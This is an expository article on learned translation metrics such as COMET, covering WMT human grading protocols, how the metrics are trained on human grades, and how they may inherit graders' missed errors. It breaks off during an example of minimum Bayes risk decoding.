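# Learned translation metrics such as COMET: their blind spots, and what people miss when they grade one translation at a time

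## How people came to grade translations one at a time, 2006 to 2021

A learned translation metric is a neural model that predicts the grade a person would give a machine translation. COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020, is among the most widely used. Some of these models compare the machine's output with a human translation, and others use only the original text and the output. Developers rely on them because human grading is slow and costs money, while a model can score a new system as often as needed. But all these models learn from earlier human grades, so they have little chance of learning about the kinds of error that graders tended to miss. The history of the metrics therefore starts with the graders and what they had on the screen.

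Take an invented example, a line from a German hospital letter and three English versions of it:

- Source: Die Klinik hat den Termin nicht abgesagt, sondern auf Donnerstag verschoben.
- Candidate A: The clinic did not cancel the appointment but moved it to Tuesday.
- Candidate B: The clinic has not called off the date, but shifted it onto Thursday
- Reference: The clinic did not cancel the appointment; it moved it to Thursday.

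The source is the text to translate. A candidate is a translation being judged, here the output of one of two machine translation systems. A reference is a translation, usually by a person, that graders or metrics compare the candidate with. A segment is the unit that gets a score, here one sentence and elsewhere often a paragraph.

Candidate A is good English but has the wrong day, while candidate B is clumsy and lacks its full stop but has the right day. In pointwise grading a person sees only one candidate at a time; in side-by-side grading they see both. Someone who grades A alone can catch the mistake, but only by checking the day against "Donnerstag" in the source. Someone who sees A next to B can see that the weekdays differ.

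Researchers test whether a metric can replace human graders by comparing its scores with human grades at two levels. Segment-level agreement concerns individual translations, such as whether the metric scores translation B above translation A when people do. System-level agreement concerns each translation system's average score over a whole test set, and therefore how the systems rank. Researchers mostly use two correlation coefficients to measure agreement. Pearson's runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Kendall's uses only the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs of items that the metric and people order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A metric can do well on systems and badly on segments because its mistakes on single sentences partly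 cancel out in the average.

### Five outputs on a screen

Many of the human grades in this field come from WMT, which started in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and later became the Conference on Machine Translation. Every year, research groups run their systems on the same test texts and people judge the outputs. The organisers rank the systems by those judgements and test automatic metrics against them.

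WMT began with absolute marks. In 2006 judges marked outputs on two five-point scales, one for adequacy (how much of the source's meaning survives) and one for fluency (whether the output is well-formed language). A year later the organisers tried out ranking as well, and measured how far annotators agreed. Their measure was kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

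Here P(A) is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means complete agreement. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) reports that agreement between annotators in these campaigns reached κ = 0.31 for adequacy marks and 0.37 for ranking whole sentences. Annotators also repeated their own judgements more reliably when ranking (0.62) than when marking adequacy (0.54). Kappas from tasks with different numbers of possible answers can be compared only roughly, but agreement looked better for side-by-side ranking when WMT adopted it. Ranking was the official method from 2008 until 2016.

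Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) critically examined the 2010 campaign in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. Annotators saw a source sentence, a reference and the outputs of five systems, and ranked each output from 1 to 5, with ties allowed, so each screen yielded ten pairwise comparisons. The organisers also included the reference among the outputs as if it were a system, to catch people who clicked at random. A system's official score was the share of its pairwise comparisons that it won or tied.

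This score sometimes ranked systems oddly. In the English–Czech task, the system CU-BOJAR won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, and PC-TRANS won or tied 62.1%. If only outright wins are counted, PC-TRANS leads with 49.4% to CU-BOJAR's 45.0%. CU-BOJAR tied more often, perhaps because its output resembled that of other entrants. A third system, CU-TECTO, beat CU-BOJAR in direct comparison, 37 times to 29 with 15 ties, but still finished below it in the official table, because each system's score also depended on which sentences it was judged on and which rivals appeared on the same screens.

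To see how much a system's rivals affected its score, Bojar and colleagues checked whether systems that were compared with the human reference more often ended up with lower scores. Over all language pairs, the correlation was close to zero (−0.107). It was −0.433 for English–German and −0.411 for English–Spanish, but 0.341 for Spanish–English, where systems compared with the reference more often tended to score higher. With about nineteen systems per language pair, correlations of that size could owe much to chance. Facing stronger rivals more often can lower a system's score, but the 2010 data did not show that this had a large effect across all language pairs.

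The more obvious problem was low agreement between annotators. Their average κ in 2010 was 0.494. WMT assumed that chance agreement on "better", "worse" or "equal" was one in three, so this κ means that two people agreed on about two comparisons out of three. Easy cases raised the average, because nearly everyone recognises that the reference is better than a machine translation; without the references, κ fell to 0.439. Agreement was also lower on longer sentences. κ dropped below 0.4, a common threshold for "moderate" agreement, for sentences of more than about ten words, and half the sentences had twenty words or more. Graham and colleagues list lower values for later campaigns, with 0.40, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.37 for 2011 to 2014.

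In the most awkward case Bojar and colleagues found, two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into exactly the same Czech string. An annotator who had both copies on the screen ranked one second and the other fifth, and in a second ranking put them fifth and fourth. So people don't always compare candidates carefully when they see them together, at least when there are five to rank.

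Comparing fewer candidates did not obviously solve this. Six people, including the two systems' main developers, compared only CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO on 63 sentences. All six gave the same label to 24% of the sentences. In total, they cast 125 votes for one system, 118 for the other, 25 for "both fine" and 110 for "both wrong". Much of the disagreement was about standards. For example, one developer accepted fifteen sentences that the other rejected outright. The 63 sentences were not a representative sample, but the exercise suggests that some of the noise in ranking came from annotators' differing tastes, which would affect any protocol. Bojar and colleagues proposed showing fewer outputs at a time or cutting long sentences into pieces, but not showing just one output.

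Ranking also took a lot of labour. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so thirteen systems make 78 pairs. The number of judgements needed to tell the systems apart grows with the square of the number of systems. In 2013, it took about 80,000 pairwise comparisons to sort the thirteen systems in the French–English task into eight clusters. WMT (2016) reported 150 trusted annotators and 939 person-hours for that year's campaign.

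Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, attacked both the cost and the luck of the draw with TrueSkill, a rating method that Microsoft had developed for players on Xbox Live. The method treats each system's ability as a bell curve with a mean μ (the current estimate) and a variance σ² (the uncertainty about it). When system 1 beats system 2, its mean goes up by

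(σ₁² / c) · v(t/c, ε/c), where t = μ₁ − μ₂ and c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The constant ε sets how close two systems must be to count as tied, and β is a free parameter. The function v is large when the result is surprising and close to zero otherwise, so beating a strong rival moves the estimate far more than beating a weak one. The loser's mean falls by the corresponding amount, and both variances shrink. The model's estimates also show which systems are still hard to separate, so it can choose the next pair to compare and spare annotators comparisons with predictable results. On the French–English data, it sorted the systems into sensible clusters with 25,000 comparisons.

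The rankings became harder to follow, because a system's place now came from a fitted model instead of something a reader could count. A method that used only the identities of the two systems, and not the sentence, could predict at most 52.5% of the individual three-way judgements in the 2013 data, and TrueSkill predicted 49.7%. Which system is better on average is therefore a weak guide to which of two particular translations is better. In WMT slides, the organisers themselves called a total ranking "somewhat bogus", partly because many entrants shared the same technology and partly because the judgements were circular, with one system beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first.

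### One candidate, one number

Direct Assessment (DA) grew out of work by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), they tested a continuous scale for fluency with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They also tried ways of checking those workers without comparing them to experts. By 2017 they had a complete method. The annotator sees a single candidate translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how adequately it conveys the meaning. In the original version, the annotator compares the candidate with a human reference translation, and so needs to know only the target language.

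Graham and colleagues gave two main reasons for leaving ranking behind. First, a ranking doesn't show how much better one candidate is than another. Second, candidates on the same screen affect each other's marks, so a decent translation is likely to score lower next to an excellent one than it would on its own. For this second reason, they concluded that each translation should be shown alone. Scores from 0 to 100 can also be averaged without modeling which candidates were compared with which, and the average stabilizes as more scores come in.

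To catch careless workers, the method mixed in pairs made of an original translation and a deliberately damaged copy, and it excluded the scores of workers who failed to score the damaged copies lower. Graham and colleagues used only crowd workers to re-run the WMT 2012 human evaluation for Spanish and English in both directions. Their system rankings agreed with the official ones, and they found more statistically significant differences between systems. The evaluation cost about US$40 per system for one language direction and one quality (adequacy or fluency). WMT tried DA in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017.

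People use a slider differently, so the scores need standardising. For each annotator one takes the mean and the standard deviation of all their scores and converts each raw score x to

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a lenient annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a strict one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the first and a 70 from the second both become z = 1. If the two have graded material of about the same quality, this removes differences in how they use the scale while preserving those between translations.

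That condition is easily broken. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example. An annotator scores four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75, so each 50 has a z-score of 0. If a very bad translation replaces one of the 50s, the scores become 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the remaining 50 has a z-score of 0.39. If a very good translation replaces it instead, the scores become 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the same 50 has a z-score of −0.39. The sentence's raw score stays the same, but its standardised score depends on the other translations in the batch, which is the kind of dependence DA was meant to end.

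Annotators who see one translation per screen still remember the earlier ones, and WMT's organisers had noted that judges calibrate their use of the scale to the general quality of what they see. In the early design, each batch of 100 translations held the same proportion from every system, so this effect roughly averaged out. The batches became uneven from 2019, when WMT began showing annotators whole documents so that they could judge sentences in context. In simulations based on the 2018 to 2020 rankings, Knowles found that an unusually good or bad system could change how the others were ordered and clustered.

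Pointwise grading provided absolute scores, simple averages and a much larger pool of possible annotators, but it lost the direct contrast between two versions of the same sentence. It reduced the influence of competing translations shown on the same screen, although some of that influence returned through the way scores were calculated. In 2018, WMT tried a compromise in which each batch contained every system's output for each source sentence, so one person graded them all on successive screens. The organisers worried that this would bring back relative judgement.

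The assumption that crowd workers could grade translations well also became less sound as systems improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), by Samuel Läubli and colleagues, points out that the studies in favour of crowd grading had used older and weaker systems. Almost anyone can tell good from bad when a machine's output is full of obvious faults, but finding the errors that remain in output that reads well takes knowledge of both languages.

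### Marking the errors: MQM and ESA

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a protocol for people with that knowledge. Two European research projects developed it between 2012 and 2018, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it for machine translation research at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators read the source and the candidate translation in the context of the document and highlight each error. They then give the error a severity and a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style. An error is major if it changes the meaning significantly enough that it may mislead the reader, or if it appears in a prominent place. Minor errors are noticeable but not misleading. Translators can also mark matters of taste as neutral, which carries no penalty.

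Annotators mark errors, and a formula converts these marks into a score. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (no errors) to 25 (worst). Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart.

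In the hospital letter example, an annotator highlights "Tuesday" in candidate A as a major mistranslation, so A scores 5. In candidate B, the annotator marks "date" as an inappropriate term (minor, 1 point), "shifted it onto" as awkward style (minor, 1 point) and the missing full stop as minor punctuation (0.1), for a total of 2.1. If two colleagues give B 1.1 and 1.0, its final score is the average of the three, 1.4. Under this scheme the clumsy B clearly beats the smooth A, but a reader who used a slider and liked good English could easily have ranked A higher.

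The formula counts only the errors the annotator notices. If the annotator misses "Tuesday", candidate A scores a perfect 0, better than B. Annotators are less likely to miss an error when they have to look for errors and label them, but it can happen, and MQM in this form is still pointwise grading.

MQM is also slow. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, is a lighter mixture of MQM and DA. Annotators mark minor and major errors without sorting them into categories, then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. Marking errors makes them read closely before they score, and they choose the score directly. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESA separated the systems into 37% more clusters than WMT's previous protocol with half as many annotations. More clusters mean finer distinctions, but not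 necessarily correct ones. As a sign that these were correct, Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human references landed in the top cluster for seven of eleven language pairs.

### Crowd grades against expert marks

*Experts, Errors, and Context* also tested the older grades. Freitag and colleagues took the WMT 2020 test sets for English–German (1,418 segments) and Chinese–English (2,000 segments), chose ten sets of translations for each, including human ones, and compared four kinds of grade. The first was WMT's official DA score. For Chinese–English, crowd workers had compared each output with a reference; for English–German, a mix of researchers and translators had worked from the source. The second and third used the same scale, from 0 to 6 with a description of the main levels, but crowd workers gave the second and professional translators gave the third. The fourth was MQM, with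 a separate group of professionals. Each segment got one rating from the crowd and three from each professional group.

Linguists had made one of the human translations, Human-P, by paraphrasing existing references as heavily as they could, with new vocabulary and sentence structure. It was correct but looked little like a literal translation.

| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 scale: rank | Professionals, 0–6 scale: rank | MQM score (lower is better) |
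| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German: Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English–German: Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| English–German: Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| English–German: Tohoku-AIP-NTT (best machine by MQM) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| Chinese–English: Human-A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Chinese–English: Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese–English: VolcTrans (best machine by MQM) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5.03 |

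Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's graders had ranked a professional Chinese–English translation last of the nine they rated, and the heavily paraphrased German one last of ten. The official system ranking for Chinese–English correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to rate.

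The two middle columns of the table suggest that the ranking reversed mainly because of the graders' expertise, rather than the error marking. Both columns used the same scale and display, and differed mainly in who graded and how many ratings each segment got. Professionals ranked the human translations first even with a plain 0–6 scale, and MQM then widened the gap. The professionals also used much more of the plain scale than the crowd did. Their averages for English–German ran from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's stayed between 4.85 and 5.31. Because all four kinds of grade were pointwise, the study doesn't show how the same people would have judged the candidates side by side.

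MQM was both one of the methods being compared and the standard used to judge them. Freitag and colleagues call it a "platinum standard", but there was no independent standard to confirm that. The agreement with the second group of professionals supports using MQM to compare whole systems, but for single segments the Kendall correlation between the two groups' grades was only about 0.5. Individual MQM annotators also differed in severity. For Chinese–English, the most lenient averaged 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, a wider gap than the one between the human translations and the best machine. The ranking held up because each annotator graded all ten versions of their assigned documents, so a strict annotator was strict with every version. Freitag and colleagues recommend this arrangement in general because comparisons between systems are more accurate when the same people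 rate the same sentences for each. Their annotators graded the ten versions in random order, and by the end they had seen many other translations of each sentence, though never together on one screen.

The study also found that almost all of the metrics in the 2020 campaign agreed with the MQM ranking of machine translation systems better than WMT's own human scores did. Metrics built on pretrained language models, such as COMET, could outperform crowd workers at this task. But when Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the comparison, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM at the system level fell from 0.637 to 0.123 for English–German and from 0.443 to 0.159 for Chinese–English. The experts saw a large difference in quality between human and machine translations, which the metrics' scores on average hardly reflected. At the segment level, the metrics' correlations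 were low even without the human translations, at 0.228 for English–German and 0.298 for Chinese–English.

### Separate and joint evaluation

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee gave a reason to think that seeing both candidates could change a grader's verdict, and not merely make it less noisy. He asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one, an average of $27 against $19. The preference reversed among people who saw only one, who offered $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one.

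Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number barely affects the price when the book is seen alone. A torn cover looks bad even without a comparison. When people see the two books together, they can also judge the number of entries. Preferences can therefore reverse when one option is better on the attribute that is hard to judge alone and the other is better on the easy one.

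The hospital letter fits this pattern. Readers can tell that candidate B is clumsy just by reading it, but they have to check the source to find that candidate A has the wrong day. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites Hsee for the idea that seeing the range of possible translations helps people judge each one.

The analogy is imperfect because Hsee's shoppers had no standard for judging 10,000 entries, while a bilingual grader always has the source, which is enough to judge A correctly on its own. A second candidate mostly draws such a grader's attention to the right word. It should help most with errors that are easy to confirm but easy to overlook, such as a wrong weekday, and much less when both candidates share the same mistake. A crowd worker who knows only the target language but sees a reference already has something to compare with. Joint evaluation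 could also mislead if the contrast makes graders penalize a difference that no reader of a single translation would mind. Measuring the effect in translation therefore requires experiments, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* in 2025 and Zouhar and colleagues in 2026 went back to showing annotators several candidates at once.

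## How COMET learns from human grades, 2020 to 2023

WMT collected its grades to rank translation systems, but they also make good training data, because each one attaches a number to a particular source and candidate. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) at the translation company Unbabel described how to train a metric on such data. They wanted to improve on metrics such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a candidate shares with the reference. In the hospital letter, BLEU would favour candidate A because it repeats most of the reference word for word, even though it gets the day wrong.

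### From three texts to one number

COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder language model already trained to fill in masked words in text from many languages. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. COMET runs the source, the candidate and the reference through the encoder separately.

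The encoder has a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own vector for each token. Different layers capture different kinds of linguistic information, so COMET blends them:

e_j = μ · (α₀e_j⁽⁰⁾ + α₁e_j⁽¹⁾ + … + α_k e_j⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here e_j⁽⁰⁾ to e_j⁽ᵏ⁾ are the vectors of token j in the different layers. During training, COMET learns the weights α, which add up to 1, and the scale μ. It then averages the token vectors of each text to get one vector each for the source (s), the candidate (h, for "hypothesis") and the reference (r).

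The averaging turns texts of any length into vectors of the same size, but it may obscure small errors. "Tuesday" is one of twelve words in candidate A, so its vector contributes only about a twelfth of the average, though it also influences the vectors of neighbouring words.

Next, COMET compares the candidate with the other two texts and joins the results into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

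The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position, and the bars mean the size of the difference at each position. If h were (0.9, 0.2) and r were (0.9, −0.4), the difference would be (0, 0.6) and the product (0.81, −0.08). The two vectors match in the first position but not in the second. Real vectors have hundreds of positions, and no single position stands for something as simple as a day of the week.

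The list does not include the source vector itself. Rei and colleagues tried adding it for 18 language pairs, and it improved Kendall correlation in only eight, by an average of 0.0009. The source still affects the score through h ⊙ s and |h − s|.

Finally, a small feed-forward network, made of a few layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step in between, turns x into a single predicted grade ŷ. Training adjusts the weights to make the mean squared error over N graded translations as small as possible:

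L = (1/N) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)²

where y_i is the human grade. Predicting 0.9 for a translation that a person graded 0.7 costs 0.04, and being off by twice as much costs four times as much. During the first pass through the data, only the new parts learn. After that the encoder learns too, at a lower rate so that it doesn't lose what it already knew.

The method works with any kind of grade. Rei and colleagues trained one regressor on 173,000 translations labelled by how much a person had to edit them to fix them, and another on 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM scores.

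### Learning from ranked pairs

A third model, COMET-RANK, learned from pairs. Each training example has a source, a reference, a better candidate h⁺ and a worse one h⁻. There is no feed-forward network. Training moves the vectors themselves, so that the better candidate ends up closer to the source and the reference than the worse one does. The loss is a triplet loss, so called because each of its two terms involves three texts:

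L = max{0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε} + max{0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε}

Here d is the straight-line distance and ε is a margin. Suppose ε is 1, the better candidate is 2.0 from the reference, and the worse one is 2.4 from it. The order is right, but the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the margin, so the second term is 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6 and training keeps pushing the candidates apart. The term drops to zero once the gap reaches 1.

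The finished model scores one candidate at a time. It computes the harmonic mean f of the candidate's distances to the source and the reference, then returns 1/(1 + f).

WMT derived these pairs from pointwise DA grades, without anyone comparing the two candidates directly. If two candidates for the same source got grades at least 25 points apart, the one with the higher grade counted as better. WMT threw out closer pairs as too ambiguous.

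### The case for COMET on the 2019 data

Rei and colleagues tested all three models on pairs of this kind from WMT 2019. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation τ and counted ties as wrong, so a metric with a score of τ got a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs right. The table below also includes BERTScore, which compares the token vectors of the candidate and the reference and is not trained on human grades.

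| Language pair | BLEU | BERTScore (better of two versions) | COMET, editing effort | COMET, MQM | COMET-RANK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 0.248 | 0.369 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.427 |
| English–Kazakh | 0.363 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.534 | 0.693 |
| English–Russian | 0.469 | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| German–English | 0.053 | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.207 | 0.202 |
| Chinese–English | 0.321 | 0.432 | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.445 |

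For English–German, COMET-RANK ordered about 71% of the pairs correctly and BLEU about 62%. For German–English, the best model ordered 60% correctly, even though the human grades in every pair were at least 25 points apart.

The paper claims that all three models beat every other metric "across the board" on translations out of English, but in its own results BERTScore beat at least one of them for Gujarati, Kazakh and Russian. COMET-RANK came first in seven of the eight pairs out of English, but it had trained on the same kind of data as the test. The MQM model is in a way more impressive, because it had the highest correlation for German–English after training on only 12,000 examples, none of them translations into English.

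Rei and colleagues suspected that the source text helped, so they trained COMET-RANK with and without it on four language pairs out of English. Adding the source raised the correlation by 0.024 to 0.051 for those pairs, and by 0.107 to 0.155 for pairs into English. The gain into English was probably larger because the model had seen English source text in training.

*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a regressor trained directly on DA grades. On single translations it did about as well as COMET-RANK, with average correlations of 0.579 against 0.587 out of English and 0.340 against 0.333 into English. It was clearly better at ordering the top five systems for each language pair, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.653, against 0.547 for COMET-RANK and 0.387 for BLEU. Rei and colleagues think the 25-point rule left COMET-RANK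 with no close candidates to train on, so it learned to separate only clearly different ones. The regressor's larger encoder, which had made COMET-RANK's training unstable, may also explain some of the difference. The main COMET models of the next three years were all regressors.

### CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX

The same team made the first reference-free COMET by removing the reference from the input and shrinking the feed-forward network to fit the smaller input. *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the shorter feature vector as containing the source vector, the candidate vector, their difference and their product.

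Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) built CometKiwi for WMT's quality estimation task. It joins the source and the candidate into one text before encoding them, so the vector for "Tuesday" can depend directly on "Donnerstag". The original COMET encodes the two texts separately and combines them only after reducing each to a single vector. CometKiwi computes its score from the vector of a special token at the start of the joined text.

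References still play a part in CometKiwi's training. The model first learns from 657,000 DA samples with references included, and then from source and candidate alone. Some versions also learn to tag each word as OK or BAD, using the loss

L = λ_s · ½(y − ŷ)² + λ_w · L_word

where L_word is the penalty for wrong tags and the two λs set the balance. A larger version a year later, by Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, improved the correlation with human judgements by up to 10 points on a scale of 100.

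Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, went further with the tags. Their model marks stretches of the candidate as minor, major or critical errors, and computes a score from them:

MQM score = (25 − e)/25, where e = minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical

The score is 0 if e reaches 25. If xCOMET marked "Tuesday" in candidate A as a major error, A would get 20/25 = 0.80, and if it marked three minor errors in candidate B, B would get 22/25 = 0.88. When a reference is available, this score has a weight of 2/9 in the final score. The rest comes from three direct predictions, which the model makes from the candidate with the source (weight 1/9), with the reference (1/3) and with both (1/3).

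In training, the model first learns to predict DA grades, then concentrates on marking errors, and finally returns to predicting scores, using about 25,000 translations that three experts had each marked. On WMT's 2022 MQM data, the larger xCOMET reached an average Kendall correlation of 0.432 for single translations, compared with 0.361 for that year's standard COMET model.

Google's MetricX is built on a different kind of language model, one that can also generate text. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the model the candidate and the reference as one text, with a label before each. A reference-free version gets the source instead of the reference, so neither version gets both. The model's output for one arbitrarily chosen vocabulary entry serves as the score, and it is trained to match the human grade, again with squared error. *MetricX-24* later merged the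 versions into one model that accepts the source, the reference or both.

| Metric | Input | Human labels | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET (2020) | source, candidate and (usually) reference, encoded separately | editing effort, MQM or DA, depending on the model | one score |
| CometKiwi (2022) | source and candidate, encoded together | DA, then more DA or MQM, in some versions with word tags | one score, in some versions also OK/BAD tags |
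| xCOMET (2023) | candidate with source, reference or both, encoded together | about 1 million DA samples, then 176,000 MQM samples, some of them synthetic | score and marked errors with severities |
| MetricX-23 (2023) | candidate with reference, or with source in the reference-free version, encoded together | DA from 2015 to 2020, then about 114,000 MQM ratings | one score |

Juraska and colleagues also compared ways of preparing the grades. Standardising each annotator's DA grades raised the Pearson correlation for single Chinese–English translations from 0.388 to 0.429 but made the metric slightly worse at ranking systems. Raw scores worked better for MQM.

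### Grades and choices

"Trained on human preferences" can mean that a model learned to predict which of two candidates people chose or, more loosely, that it learned the grades people gave to candidates. The COMET regressors, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX fit only the loose sense. So does COMET-RANK, because the pairs it learned from were made by subtracting one separate grade from another. If a grader missed the wrong weekday in candidate A, the difference between the grades doesn't reflect that error either. Someone choosing between A and B would at least have had both weekdays in view.

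Züfle and colleagues point out that people often grade several translations in sequence, so a grade can reflect other translations that the metric never receives.

### The inheritance argument

If graders overlook an error, a metric trained on their grades should learn to overlook it as well. This follows from the squared-error loss. Suppose that many people grade the same translation and the model has to predict one number c for all of them. The average loss is

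average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (mean of y − c)²

The model can't do anything about the variance, so the best it can do is set c to the mean grade.

Take an invented example. A source gives a dose of 5 mg. Candidate A is fluent but has 50 mg, and candidate B is stilted but correct, and graders give it 80. Graders who miss the error in A give it 95, and graders who see it give it 40. If 8 in 10 miss it, A averages

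0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84

and a model that has learned this average perfectly will rank A above B. If only 2 in 10 miss it, A averages 51 and B wins easily. The order flips when about 73% of graders miss the error. A way of grading that made people notice more errors could therefore change what the metric prefers, even with the same model and the same translations.

Averaging partly cancels out the differences between strict and lenient graders, but it doesn't correct for overlooked errors, because overlooking an error only ever raises a grade. A model can likewise average away the random scatter in its training grades and still keep whatever most graders had in common, including their oversights. This also helps explain how metrics could agree with experts better than the crowd did in 2020.

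The same example has a different result for COMET-RANK. Graders who miss the error put A only 15 points ahead of B, so the 25-point rule excludes the pair. Graders who catch it put B 40 points ahead, so the pair is kept. But if B had scored 65 instead of 80, graders who missed the error would have put A 30 points ahead, and most of the training pairs would have been in the wrong order.

Experiments suggest that COMET learns patterns in the grades that have nothing to do with the translation it is scoring. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained it after removing the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese grades. The average score on an unchanged English–Chinese test set rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest quarter instead, it fell to 0.751. In another experiment, they put the year of the WMT campaign in front of each training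 translation. Grades had averaged 0.721 in 2019 and 0.749 in 2021, and the retrained model scored the same test translations at 0.737 with "2019" in front and 0.749 with "2021". These results show that COMET learns the general level of its training grades. Testing whether it also learns graders' particular oversights would take an experiment that varied how many errors the graders caught.

The argument also depends on the model distinguishing a wrong dose from a right one. Real training sets rarely contain many grades for the same translation, so the model has to generalise from grades of similar translations. If the vectors for "5 mg" and "50 mg" are nearly the same, or if wrong doses are very rare in the data, the model may give A a high score even though every grader caught the error. From the outside, that score looks the same as one learned from graders who missed the error.

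In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) combined a regressor trained on DA with a model trained first on DA and then on MQM. They tested the parts on translations with planted errors, such as wrong numbers and names, and the DA regressor did worst overall. This would be expected if DA graders overlook more errors than MQM experts do, but the two parts also differed in their encoders and in how they processed the texts, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the grades. Among the reference-free models, one trained on DA did better on the planted errors than the MQM-trained model. Training on DA grades therefore does not by itself make a metric miss these errors.

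Training data that no human graded weakens the argument further. An engineer can change 5 mg to 50 mg in a correct translation and give the result a low score, even if graders would have missed the error. xCOMET's training data included artificial hallucinations, such as translations replaced with unrelated sentences, and an existing collection of translations with deliberate errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues swapped numbers in translations that the metric had found flawless, the xCOMET models failed to mark any error in at most 3.2% of cases. For swapped names, they failed in up to 9.8%. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the bad examples in the training data caused the improvement over earlier COMET models, but they didn't test this by training a version without those examples.

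In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) largely fixed failures that the human-graded data did not cover by adding synthetic examples with assigned scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) kept the mix of DA, MQM and synthetic examples. The method works for errors that someone has thought of and can produce in bulk. For subtler mistranslations, the metric still depends on what graders noticed, and as of 2024 Zouhar and colleagues considered the effect of annotation quality on learned metrics unknown. A direct test would be to collect separate and side-by-side grades for the same translations, train the same model on each set, and compare how the two versions score planted errors.

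## Bad translations that score well, 2022 to 2024

If metrics learn graders' oversights or fail to distinguish wrong numbers from right ones, they should give some bad translations high scores. From 2022 on, researchers looked for such translations, mostly using COMET.

A metric can ignore an error, penalise it too little or even reward it. Suppose a metric gives a correct translation of the hospital letter 0.85, and "Thursday" is then changed to "Tuesday". If the score stays at 0.85, the metric ignores the error. If it drops to 0.84, while a harmless typo lowers it by 0.10, the metric penalises the wrong day too little. If it rises to 0.87, the metric rewards the error. Nearly all the metrics in these tests were released in 2022 or earlier, so the results don't establish how the 2025 and 2026 versions behave.

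### Letting the metric choose

Planting an error in a good translation shows whether a metric notices it, but someone has to think of the error first. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can turn up errors that nobody thought of. It is a way of choosing a translation. Translation systems usually output something close to the most probable translation under their own model, which they find with a procedure called beam search. With MBR decoding, the system generates many candidates and keeps the one that a metric scores as most similar, on average, to the whole set. There is no reference at this stage, so the candidates take turns standing in for one:

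y* = the h in C with the highest value of (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, h′), summed over every h′ in S

Here x is the source, C is the set of candidates, S is the set of stand-in references (often the same as C), and u is the metric's score for h with h′ as the reference.

Suppose a system produces three candidates for the hospital letter. Candidate 1 has "Tuesday", and candidates 2 and 3 have "Thursday". These invented scores come from a metric that ignores the weekday:

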